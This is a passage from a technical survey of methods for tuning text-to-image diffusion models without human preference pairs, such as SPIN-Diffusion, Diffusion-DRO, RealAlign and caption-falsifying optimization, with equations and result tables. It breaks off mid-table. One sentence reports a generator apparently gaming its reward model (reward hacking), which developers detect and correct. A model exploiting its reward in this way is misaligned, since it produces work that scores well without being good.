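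Denoising training approximately minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations, so it penalises a model far more for giving a demonstration too little probability than for generating unwanted images. Suppose 5% of a model's images have malformed hands and none of the demonstrations do. Removing the malformed images and spreading their probability over the good ones would lower the average by only about 0.05. If the model instead gave 1% of the demonstrations a millionth of their proper probability, the average would rise by about 0.14.

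Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, argue that a network of limited size therefore spreads its probability too widely, which can produce blurry or implausible images. Their remedy is to train on two sets of images, real ones and samples from a frozen copy of the model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses a separate network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones. Zheng and colleagues build the discriminator out of the generator itself:

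$$d_\theta(x) = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

The discriminator $d_\theta(x)$ estimates the probability that image $x$ is real. The best possible discriminator is $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $d_\theta$ equals it only when $p_\theta = p_{\text{data}}$. Training the discriminator therefore moves the generator towards the real data.

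The method lowered FID from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at a resolution of 512 pixels. Each round of training took less than 1% of the passes over the data that pretraining took. But a better FID doesn't mean more pleasing images, as the Pick-a-Pic test showed. To make a generator's images more pleasing in this way, a developer needs real images that are better than average.

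### SPIN-Diffusion: competing with an earlier copy

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, applied the same idea to text-to-image models. Their method, SPIN-Diffusion, adapts a technique for language models and borrows its vocabulary from game-playing programs that improve by playing against themselves. The main player is the model in training, and the opponent is a frozen copy from the previous round. Each round has four steps:

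1. Freeze a copy of the current model as the opponent.
2. Generate an image with the opponent for each prompt in the demonstration set.
3. Train the main player to tell the demonstrations from the opponent's images.
4. Use the trained main player as the opponent in the next round.

The third step needs a score that is high for demonstrations and low for generated images. As in Diffusion-DPO, the score covers a whole denoising path $x_{0:T}$, from finished image to pure noise. It is $\lambda$ times the log-ratio between the path's probability under the main player, $p_\theta$, and under the opponent, $p_{\theta_k}$. With $x$ for a demonstration's path and $x'$ for a generated one, the loss is

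$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\theta_k}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(x'_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\theta_k}(x'_{0:T} \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is a decreasing convex function, such as $-\log\sigma$.

In principle, the opponent should next learn to produce images that score highly, without moving too far from its old weights. This is the reward-and-penalty problem from RLHF, and its exact solution multiplies $p_{\theta_k}$ by the exponential of the score divided by $\lambda$. With this score, the product is $p_\theta$, so the main player is already the best possible new opponent, and the fourth step only has to copy its weights.

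Training on full paths would require storing every intermediate image, so Yuan and colleagues take the same shortcuts as Diffusion-DPO. When $\ell$ is $-\log\sigma$, the resulting loss has the same form as the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the demonstration as the winner and the model's own image as the loser. The reference model changes every round. SPIN-Diffusion therefore needs no annotated pairs, but its loss is still computed on pairs of images.

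Yuan and colleagues prove that if the model exactly matches the distribution of the demonstrations, another round of training can't lower the loss, because the model's images are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. They also prove that if ordinary fine-tuning could still improve the model, another round will change it, given a suitable $\beta$. Neither result guarantees that the model will come to match the demonstrations. The first also implies that a model that has matched mediocre demonstrations can't improve further by training on them.

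### Results after three rounds

Yuan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic. The table gives average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Model | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.20 | 0.2699 | 0.816 | 5.77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the winners | 21.45 | 0.2749 | 1.105 | 5.95 |
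| Diffusion-DPO, their own run | 21.89 | 0.2753 | 1.050 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 0.2728 | 1.013 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 0.2751 | 1.109 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 0.2759 | 1.124 | 6.25 |

According to the paper's introduction, the model after three rounds beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 79.8% of prompts by PickScore and 88.4% by aesthetic score. An appendix table lists these win rates as 87.0% and 93.8%. The paper does not explain the difference, but the lead over the original model is large in both cases. Against Diffusion-DPO, the win rates in the appendix are 62.4% by PickScore and 86.8% by aesthetic score, but only about 56% by HPS and ImageReward.

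These figures come from favourable conditions. For each prompt, Yuan and colleagues generated five images and kept the one with the highest average over the same four scores. They report no comparison by human judges.

PickScore and HPS fell when Yuan and colleagues kept training against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of changing the opponent. The three rounds also needed different settings. They ran for 50, 500 and 200 training steps, and the learning rate was 400 times lower in the third round than in the first two.

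### Diffusion-DRO: one round and a threshold

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* introduces Diffusion-DRO, which replaces the separate rounds with one continuous run. The method starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The reward should give demonstrations a higher average score than the current model's outputs. Classic inverse reinforcement learning alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy (here, the generator) under that reward, and this alternation can be unstable.

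Diffusion-DRO avoids the alternation by writing the reward as a log-ratio between a trainable diffusion model $p_\phi$ and the reference model:

$$R_\phi = \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Substituting $R_\phi$ into the exact solution of the RLHF problem cancels both $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $Z(c)$ and leaves $p_\phi$. The network that defines the reward is already the best generator for it, so only one network needs training. A second copy, with weights $\theta$, supplies the negatives. One update works like this:

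1. Take a demonstration and its prompt, pick a noise level and add noise to the image.
2. Starting from pure noise, run the policy copy on the same prompt down to that noise level, and record the noise it predicts there.
3. Compute $g^{+}$, the fall in the trained network's denoising error on the demonstration since tuning began.
4. Compute $g^{-}$, the same quantity for the generated image, with the policy copy's prediction as the target.
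5. Lower the loss $\max(m,\; g^{-} - g^{+})$, where $m$ is a small negative number.
6. After every $M$ updates, copy the trained weights into the policy.

The threshold $m$ stops training on examples that the model already ranks correctly by a sufficient margin. The developers set it to −0.001. If the error on a demonstration has fallen by 0.0020 and $g^{-}$ is 0.0005, the difference is −0.0015, which is below the threshold, so the loss stays at −0.001 and the example doesn't change the weights. If $g^{-}$ is 0.0015 instead, the difference is −0.0005, which is above the threshold, so training on the example continues.

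The published setting of $M = 1$ seems to remove most of the negatives' influence. The weights are copied after every update, so the trained network and the policy are identical when the next update begins. Their predictions on the generated image are therefore the same, and the squared difference between them and its gradient are both zero. As written, the algorithm then learns only from the demonstrations, and the generated images' only effect is on when the threshold applies. The developers warn that copying the weights too often makes it harder to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's outputs. Their code may differ from the written algorithm, for instance by using the running average of the weights that they also keep.

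### Results with 500 demonstrations

The developers used Diffusion-DRO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 images from Pick-a-Pic v2. They also applied standard fine-tuning to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same images, and started new runs of Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO from the resulting model. The table gives Diffusion-DRO's win rates, in per cent, on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIP score |
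|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 48.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO after fine-tuning | 64.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| Diffusion-KTO after fine-tuning | 70.2 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 64.0 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 56.2 | 64.8 | 70.6 | 58.2 |

Much of the gain over the original model comes from the 500 images themselves. Plain fine-tuning on them raised ImageReward from 0.18 to 0.76, and Diffusion-DRO raised it to 0.85. Plain fine-tuning also beat the released SPIN-Diffusion model on HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, so better demonstrations can matter more than a better loss.

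People preferred Diffusion-DRO's images to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 75% of prompts, to those of the fine-tuned Diffusion-DPO on 56.67%, and to those of the fine-tuned Diffusion-KTO on 66.67%. Each comparison used 60 prompts and took the majority of 35 votes on each. With so few prompts, the result against Diffusion-DPO has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points and could be a tie. The study did not include plain fine-tuning, but Diffusion-KTO is a reasonable stand-in because it barely changed the automatic scores of the fine-tuned model it started from.

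Prompt following, as measured by CLIP score, did not clearly improve. Diffusion-DRO scored higher than the original model on 48.4% of Pick-a-Pic prompts and 46.6% of HPS v2 benchmark prompts. The average scores were nearly equal, at 0.3390 against the original's 0.3369 on Pick-a-Pic and 0.3521 against 0.3532 on HPS v2. Diffusion-DRO's developers attribute the decline under plain fine-tuning to the text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 shares with CLIP, since tuning moves the generator away from what the encoder originally learned.

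The choice of demonstrations probably matters too. The developers selected the 500 images with HPS v2, whose annotators considered how well an image matched its prompt mainly as a tie-breaker. When the developers selected 500 images with PickScore instead, the trained model's average CLIP score rose above the original model's on both sets, to 0.3446 and 0.3560.

### Human preferences behind the demonstrations

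Yuan and colleagues describe SPIN-Diffusion as "eliminating the necessity for human preference data", and its loss does need only images and prompts. But their experiment still relied on human preferences, because every demonstration was an image that a Pick-a-Pic user had preferred to another. The Diffusion-DRO demonstrations also depend on human comparisons, because they are the 500 images, out of about 1.03 million, that scored highest on HPS v2, a model trained on such comparisons.

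Human judgement enters the curated sets as well:

| Demonstrations | Number of images | Human judgement behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Emu | 2,000 | Likes, then two rounds of selection by annotators |
| Alchemist | 3,350 | Filters trained on rated images; 1,000 images scored by hand |
| SPIN-Diffusion | All the winners in Pick-a-Pic | A choice between two images for each comparison |
| Diffusion-DRO | 500 | The comparisons used to train HPS v2 |

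A developer with good photographs can avoid pairwise judgements, as Emu's developers did, but will usually need some other form of selection. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to avoiding human preferences altogether. It trains the model by contrasting real video clips with the model's own clips for the same prompts, without a reward model, although the real clips come from a curated dataset. Other researchers have used the Diffusion-DRO loss as a first stage when training on real photographs.

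The SPIN-Diffusion and Diffusion-DRO results might not carry over to another collection for a second reason. Both studies took their demonstrations from Pick-a-Pic, which includes images from generators stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some of that model's improvement may therefore come from imitating stronger generators, regardless of which images people preferred. Training on random images from the same generators would measure this effect, but neither study reports such a test. The same demonstrations could even harm the finished SDXL.

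### The cost of generating negatives

Training with self-generated negatives requires running the sampler for each one, in addition to the one noise prediction per training example that ordinary fine-tuning needs. Diffusion-DRO made 1,600 updates with 256 examples each, or 409,600 generated samples, with up to 20 denoising steps per sample. Training took 20 to 25 hours on four consumer graphics cards (RTX 3090s), or 80 to 100 GPU hours. Diffusion-DRO reduced the computation by using a fast sampler and leaving out guidance, which normally doubles the number of predictions.

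SPIN-Diffusion can generate its negatives in bulk at the start of each round, which is simpler to organise. With eight GPUs and the reported batch settings, each step would use 2,048 demonstrations, and the 750 steps would need about 1.5 million negatives unless some were reused. Stored negatives also become outdated as the model improves, which may be one reason long training against the same opponent lowered the scores.

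A third approach trains a separate reward model on demonstrations and generated images. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses such a model to train the generator by reinforcement learning. When generated images score higher on average than the demonstrations, the developers treat this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the reward model with the new images as negatives. This updates the negatives only when necessary, but it requires the separate reward model that SPIN-Diffusion and Diffusion-DRO were designed to avoid.

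### Copying a narrow style

Training on a small set of demonstrations repeats each image many times. Each of the 500 images in the Diffusion-DRO run appeared about 800 times, and each of Emu's could have appeared up to 480 times. Dai and colleagues stopped training Emu after at most 15,000 steps, even though the loss was still falling. They found that longer training caused overfitting and made the model worse at general subjects. A falling loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop, and the developer needs to check images generated from a broad set of prompts.

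The style of the demonstrations also affects images it doesn't suit. Emu's annotators looked for vibrant colours and avoided pictures dominated by one colour, so a user who wants a muted, foggy landscape may have to work harder to get one. Startsev and colleagues note that models tuned on anime or classical paintings usually lose some broader ability. While building Alchemist, they adjusted a quality filter so it would not favour architecture and interiors.

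Self-generated negatives may strengthen this effect. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so the subject tends to cancel out, but any consistent difference in style remains. If every demonstration is a glossy digital painting and the model's own images are more varied, the loss rewards glossiness. Preference scores won't reveal the problem because they are computed one image at a time and don't measure how similar a model's images have become to each other.

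### Training on the model's own best images

A model can also supply the good examples. In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 prompts, had a language model write several variations of each, and generated images for all of them. They kept groups in which a rewritten prompt had produced a better image than the original according to HPS v2.1, PickScore and the aesthetic score. They then fine-tuned on the 100 of the remaining 2,312 images with the highest combined score, giving more weight to those that stood out from others for the same prompt.

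On HPS v2 prompts, this raised SDXL's ImageReward from 0.819 to 1.312, compared with 1.037 for Diffusion-DPO. The selection did not use ImageReward. Fine-tuning took about 4 GPU hours, against 638 for Diffusion-DPO, but these figures exclude the time spent generating and scoring tens of thousands of candidates. The count of 100 samples also excludes the human comparisons used to train HPS v2.1 and PickScore.

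Sun and colleagues conclude that a few excellent images work better than many good ones, but their own test only partly supports this. Training on the best 100 images gave an ImageReward of 1.138, compared with 0.987 for all 2,312. However, 500 images chosen at random gave 1.110, and even the 500 with the lowest scores gave 1.040. The number of images and the length of training may matter more than how the images are ranked.

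Repeating the process eventually makes the model worse. In *Generating on Generated* (2025), Zhang, Wei and colleagues, a different team from the advertising study's, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on its own images for eight rounds. Without any selection or weighting of the images, the model became worse than the original. It gradually lost fine detail, and a prompt for a dog eventually produced only a rough outline. The researchers attribute the decline to errors, such as five-legged dogs, that enter the training set and become more common with each round.

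RSIDiff slows this decline in three ways. It uses clear and detailed prompts, keeps only 300 images per round, chosen by automatic scorers, and gives less weight to images far from those the original model produced. With these measures, the model improved for six rounds and then began to decline. Eight participants compared the sixth-round model with the original and preferred its images 69.0% of the time for visual appeal and 77.2% for prompt match.

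With looser selection, at 1,000 or 2,000 images per round, the model improved faster at first than with 300, but its progress slowed sooner, after the third round, and its PickScore fell. With only 100 images per round, it improved less than with 300. For the newer Stable Diffusion 3, Zhang and colleagues chose 1,000 images by hand in each of three rounds from those that passed the automatic filters.

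SPIN-Diffusion is less exposed to this decay because it uses the model's own images as negatives and keeps the same demonstrations in every round. Its PickScore gains still shrank quickly, from 0.47 in the first round to 0.29 in the second and 0.05 in the third, and Yuan and colleagues did not report a fourth.

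## Creating the worse example automatically

SPIN-Diffusion and Diffusion-DRO compare each demonstration with a new image from the generator. The two images usually differ in composition, lighting and style as well as quality, and the loss doesn't separate the differences that matter from the rest. A developer can make a narrower comparison by starting from one good image and either damaging it or giving it a false caption. Nobody has to label the pair, because the developer already knows which example is worse.

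### Repainting part of a photograph

Chen and colleagues make their pairs from the professional photographs in HPDv3. Their method, RealAlign, prepares the data in four steps:

1. Score 25,096 photographs for colourfulness and keep the 10,475 with above-average scores.
2. Find the most eye-catching region of each photograph with U²-Net, a network that detects salient objects.
3. Have a weak model, the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, repaint that region from the caption. The background and layout stay the same.
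4. Keep a pair only if the photograph's PickScore exceeds the repainted copy's by at least 0.02, which leaves 4,041 pairs. Of these, keep the 512 whose photographs have the highest PickScores.

The repainted region often has distorted texture or structure, or no longer fits the caption. But weak repainting doesn't guarantee a clearly worse picture, since fewer than 40% of the copies passed the PickScore check. If the developer repainted all 25,096 photographs, the whole pipeline would take about 52 GPU hours on one RTX 3090. Filtering by colour first cuts that by more than half.

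Training has two stages because photographs look quite different from the generator's own images, which makes it hard for the generator to learn from the pairs straight away. The first stage uses the Diffusion-DRO loss, with the photographs as demonstrations, to make the generator's images more like them. The second stage runs ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the pairs, with the first-stage model as the reference. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second stage makes 1,000 updates with 256 pairs each, so each of the 512 pairs appears about 500 times.

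### 512 pairs against 851,000

Chen and colleagues compared RealAlign with Diffusion-DPO trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2. The table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DrawBench, another prompt set. HPSv3 is the scorer that Ma and colleagues trained on HPDv3, and DeQA is a model that rates technical image quality.

| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
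|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| | 851,000 human-labelled | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| | 512 synthetic | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 | 5.44 |
| | 851,000 human-labelled | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 | 5.44 |
| | 512 synthetic | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 | 5.55 |

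RealAlign matches or beats Diffusion-DPO in every column, but on a sixth score, UnifiedReward, Diffusion-DPO is ahead by 0.01 on the larger model. Training with RealAlign also improves a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already trained with Diffusion-DPO.

The contrast between 512 and 851,000 is less impressive than it looks, because the full Pick-a-Pic dataset is a fairly weak baseline. Yang and colleagues got better results from 5,000 selected pairs than from the whole dataset. Its images also came from much older models than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so it suits that model poorly, and training on it lowered the model's DeQA score. The large gains on HPSv3 also call for some caution, because HPSv3 was trained on a dataset that contains these same professional photographs.

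Eighteen people compared images for 60 prompts and preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with RealAlign to both the original model and the Diffusion-DPO version. Although the tuning used photographs, a majority preferred RealAlign to the original on 11 of the 15 anime prompts and 11 of the 15 concept art prompts. Against Diffusion-DPO, RealAlign won 9 of the anime prompts and 10 of the concept art prompts, which is too few to rule out a tie.

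### How much PickScore contributed

PickScore, which learned from human choices, selected the 512 pairs, though no person labelled them. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this selection on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without any of the filters, the tuned model reached a PickScore of 20.88 and an ImageReward of 0.22, both below the Diffusion-DPO results. With just the PickScore filter added, which kept the top 512 photographs, these rose to 21.05 and 0.32. Adding the colour filter and the check for visible damage raised ImageReward to 0.38 but made little difference to PickScore.

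So RealAlign needed a scorer trained on human comparisons to match training on human-labelled pairs on these two measures, but not to improve technical quality. The unfiltered version already had a DeQA score of 3.94, well above Diffusion-DPO's 3.78.

The number of pairs mattered less than their selection. Going from 256 to 512 pairs improved most scores, but larger sets added little further improvement. However, the pairs were ranked by PickScore, so larger sets also contained lower-scoring photographs, and the experiment can't separate the effects of quantity and quality.

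### What each stage and each kind of damage adds

Chen and colleagues also ran each stage separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| Photographs as demonstrations (stage 1) | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 | 5.57 |
| Photographs against repainted copies (stage 2) | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Both | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |

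The repainted copies account for nearly all the gain in DeQA. On their own, they barely change PickScore or HPSv3, where more of the gain comes from the demonstrations. This would make sense if damaged copies mainly teach a generator to avoid visible flaws.

The method used to damage the image made little difference. Repainting the region with a stronger model gave a PickScore of 21.05 with PixArt-α and 20.96 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The DeQA score was lowest with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at 3.89, perhaps because its repainting left fewer flaws to learn from. Skipping the repainting and using a new Stable Diffusion 1.5 image for the same caption as the worse example still gave a PickScore of 21.05 and a DeQA score of 4.00. That version needs no saliency detector or inpainting model, and it closely resembles SPIN-Diffusion with a fixed opponent.

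The choice of good images mattered much more. Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with images from Pick-a-Pic v2 and then with popular images from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated pictures.

| Source of the good images | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
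| Popular Civitai images | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

Training on the Civitai images gave better results than training on the photographs on every score, which weakens the argument that real images are especially useful for training. The Civitai images' popularity reflects human preference, and many probably came from generators much stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scorers may also favour the polished look of generated art, since most of them were trained on generated images. Chen and colleagues did not ask people to compare the version trained on photographs with the one trained on Civitai images.

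### Keeping the image and falsifying the caption

Damaging an image takes a second image model. Changing its caption takes only a language model, and the result tests something different, namely whether the generator pays attention to the words. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* calls this approach Text Preference Optimization. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, receives each caption with an instruction to change one element, so that the new caption describes a similar but different picture. There are four kinds of edit:

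- **Content:** add, remove or replace an object, or change the number of objects, such as three trees to five.
- **Attributes:** change a material, texture or artistic style. The instruction rules out simple colour changes.
- **Space and movement:** change a pose or the arrangement of objects.
- **Context:** change the background, weather, lighting or time of day.

The training example is now one image $x$ with a true caption $c^w$ and a false caption $c^l$. The DPO version, TDPO, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two captions and asks which one suits the image better. Following the usual DPO argument, the reward of a caption is

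$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(c \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This contains the probability of a caption given an image, while a text-to-image model provides the probability of an image given a caption. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, p(c)}{p(x)}$$

The captions come from a fixed dataset, so $p(c)$ is the same for the tuned and reference models and drops out of their ratio. This leaves

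$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last two terms would be very hard to compute, but they depend only on the image. Both captions belong to the same image, so these terms cancel, as the prompt-only term does in ordinary DPO. The finished loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c^w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c^w)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c^l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c^l)}\right)\right]$$

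For a diffusion model, the log-ratios again become differences in squared error. The model denoises the same noisy picture twice, once with each caption. Training lowers its error with the true caption and raises it with the false one. If the captions differ only in whether the scene is "inside" or "outside" a building, the model has to use that word to distinguish them.

TKTO, the KTO version, uses each reward separately, so the image-only terms don't cancel. Its developers remove them by defining the reward as the first term alone.

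### Limiting the push away from false captions

Both losses made the images worse after several hundred training steps. The developers blame the part of the loss that raises the error on false captions, since that error has no upper limit. The two captions may also differ by a single word, so greatly raising the error on one can easily raise it on the other.

They therefore cap the error that counts towards the loss:

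$$\min\big(e_\theta^l,\; e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l + \lambda\big)$$

Here $e_\theta^l$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l$ are the tuned and reference models' errors with the false caption. Suppose the reference error is 0.100 and $\lambda$ is 0.003. Once the tuned model's error passes 0.103, raising it further no longer lowers the loss. The model can then lower the loss on that example only by denoising the picture better with its true caption.

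### Better prompt matching, weaker preference scores

The first experiment used images made by DALL·E 3, an OpenAI generator much stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and then trained it further with each preference method. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO needed a worse image, so the fine-tuned model generated one from the false caption. The table gives percentage win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts.

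| Method | PickScore | CLIP score | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.1 | 52.4 | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 64.9 |
| TDPO | 74.6 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 78.8 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 73.5 | 52.6 | 63.7 | 71.6 |
| TKTO | 73.6 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning on DALL·E 3 images, but false captions add to it in every column. Generating images from the same false captions and using those as the worse examples worked less well, and with Diffusion-DPO it lowered HPS v2 and ImageReward below the fine-tuned model's results. Results on the other three prompt sets were similar, except that Diffusion-KTO had the best PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with a win rate of 77.4% against 75.2% for TDPO.

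The second experiment is a harder test because it compares false captions with real human preferences. TDPO and TKTO used only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic for training, while the other methods could use the comparisons. The win rates below are for Pick-a-Pic test prompts. DSPO is related to Diffusion-DPO but adjusts the denoising target instead of comparing errors.

| Method | Training data | PickScore | CLIP score | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
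|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Images and captions | 70.2 | 61.2 | 84.2 | 76.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Human-labelled pairs | 71.6 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| TDPO | Winners, true and false captions | 70.6 | 62.6 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Diffusion-KTO | Human likes and dislikes | 71.4 | 60.0 | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| TKTO | Winners, true and false captions | 74.6 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 74.0 |
| DSPO | Human-labelled pairs | 73.6 | 61.8 | 84.8 | 78.0 |

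TDPO's PickScore win rate is lower than Diffusion-DPO's here (70.6% against 71.6%), although the paper states that TDPO consistently outperforms Diffusion-DPO. With 500 prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance. On HPS v2, Diffusion-KTO, DSPO and plain fine-tuning all beat both caption methods by about 9 to 13 points. On PartiPrompts, TDPO beats Diffusion-DPO on PickScore (67.1% against 61.2%), but the other methods lead by even more on HPS v2.

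TDPO and TKTO have the highest CLIP scores in both experiments, which fits the idea that false captions can teach a model to match images to text. The comparison is not exact, since the developers took the competitors' results from another paper. They also chose their own checkpoints using automatic scores, and no people judged the results. In the second experiment, people had already preferred every image over an alternative.

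Removing one kind of edit at a time showed that content edits matter most for prompt matching. Without them, TDPO's CLIP win rate on PartiPrompts fell from 57.3% to 55.6%. Spatial edits were less useful, and TKTO did slightly better on several scores without them. The developers suspect that many spatial edits are ambiguous, since swapping "left" for "right" in a caption may leave it true from another point of view. Making two or three edits to a caption instead of one had no consistent effect.

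### Weakening the prompt

Kim and colleagues use a shortened prompt to change the denoising target itself. Their method, Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization (DDSPO), is a response to their objection that Diffusion-DPO doesn't learn from the model's actual denoising steps. The annotation-free version works like this:

1. Take a prompt $c$ and randomly delete 40% to 70% of its words or word pieces to make a damaged prompt $c^-$.
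2. Generate one image from each prompt with the reference model, and add noise to both images to get $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$.
3. Have the reference model predict the noise in $x_t^w$ with the full prompt and in $x_t^l$ with the damaged one. These predictions become the good and bad targets.
4. Have the tuned model predict the noise in both images with the full prompt.
5. Train the tuned model to stay near the good target and move away from the bad one, using a loss of the same form as Diffusion-DPO's.

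Write $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the two models' predictions. The loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta[A - B])$, averaged over prompts and noise levels, with

$$A = \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^w, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, c)\|^2$$

$$B = \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^l, c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^l, c^-) - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^l, c)\|^2$$

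Diffusion-DPO would also subtract the reference model's error in $A$, but that error is zero here because the target is the reference model's own prediction. The two models are identical when training starts, so $A$ is already at its minimum and can only keep the tuned model close to the reference model. All the improvement has to come from $B$, which grows as the tuned model's prediction moves away from what the reference model would predict with half the prompt missing.

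DDSPO removes only part of the mismatch that Kim and colleagues object to. Its targets come from the model, but its noisy images are still finished images with added noise, as in Diffusion-DPO.

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200,000 prompts. T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, automatically tests whether an image contains the right objects, attributes and relationships. A lower FID is better.

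| Training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the generated pairs | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.02 |
| DDSPO on the same pairs | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.39 |

About three quarters of the GenEval gain comes from the pairs, and ordinary Diffusion-DPO would also achieve that part. The new targets account for the rest and limit the rise in FID. Kim and colleagues attribute part of that rise to the training prompts, which came from Stable Diffusion users and lead to less photographic images.

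DDSPO also raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.523 to 0.605. IterComp, which relies on reward models trained on human preferences, reached 0.611. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, DDSPO raised the overall score from 0.712 to 0.738. The score for drawing two objects rose from 0.86 to 0.95, but the score for counting fell from 0.66 to 0.52.

The procedure resembles classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that pushes each prediction away from one made with no prompt. To test whether a guidance-like target would be enough, Kim and colleagues trained the model to match the full-prompt prediction plus a multiple of its difference from the damaged-prompt prediction. The GenEval score fell to 0.320, well below that of the untuned model, so keeping the two predictions as separate targets was essential.

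Generating 200,000 pairs with SDXL for DDSPO took about five days on one H100 GPU, and training took another day. A variant that needs less compute uses an image that the model made for some other prompt as $x_t^l$, instead of generating one from a damaged prompt. This works because a very noisy image contains little information and the prompt largely determines the prediction. The variant scored 0.489 on GenEval and 0.384 on T2I-CompBench, close to the full method's results.

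A developer can also weaken the model instead of the prompt. *Self-NPO* (2025) fine-tunes a copy of the generator on the generator's output from sampling runs that stop early. This makes the copy worse, so it represents what the generator should avoid. The method requires neither preference labels nor complete sampling runs.

### Choosing what to damage

The damage should affect the quality that the developer wants to improve. Kim and colleagues tested this by damaging prompts in three ways. They deleted words, had the language model LLaMA3-8B remove or generalise important elements, or had it make the described picture uglier with terms such as "blurry" and "washed out". Before training, they generated images from 1,000 damaged prompts and measured the effect.

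| Damage to the prompt | Similarity to the original image | Aesthetic score of the damaged image | GenEval after training | HPS v2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
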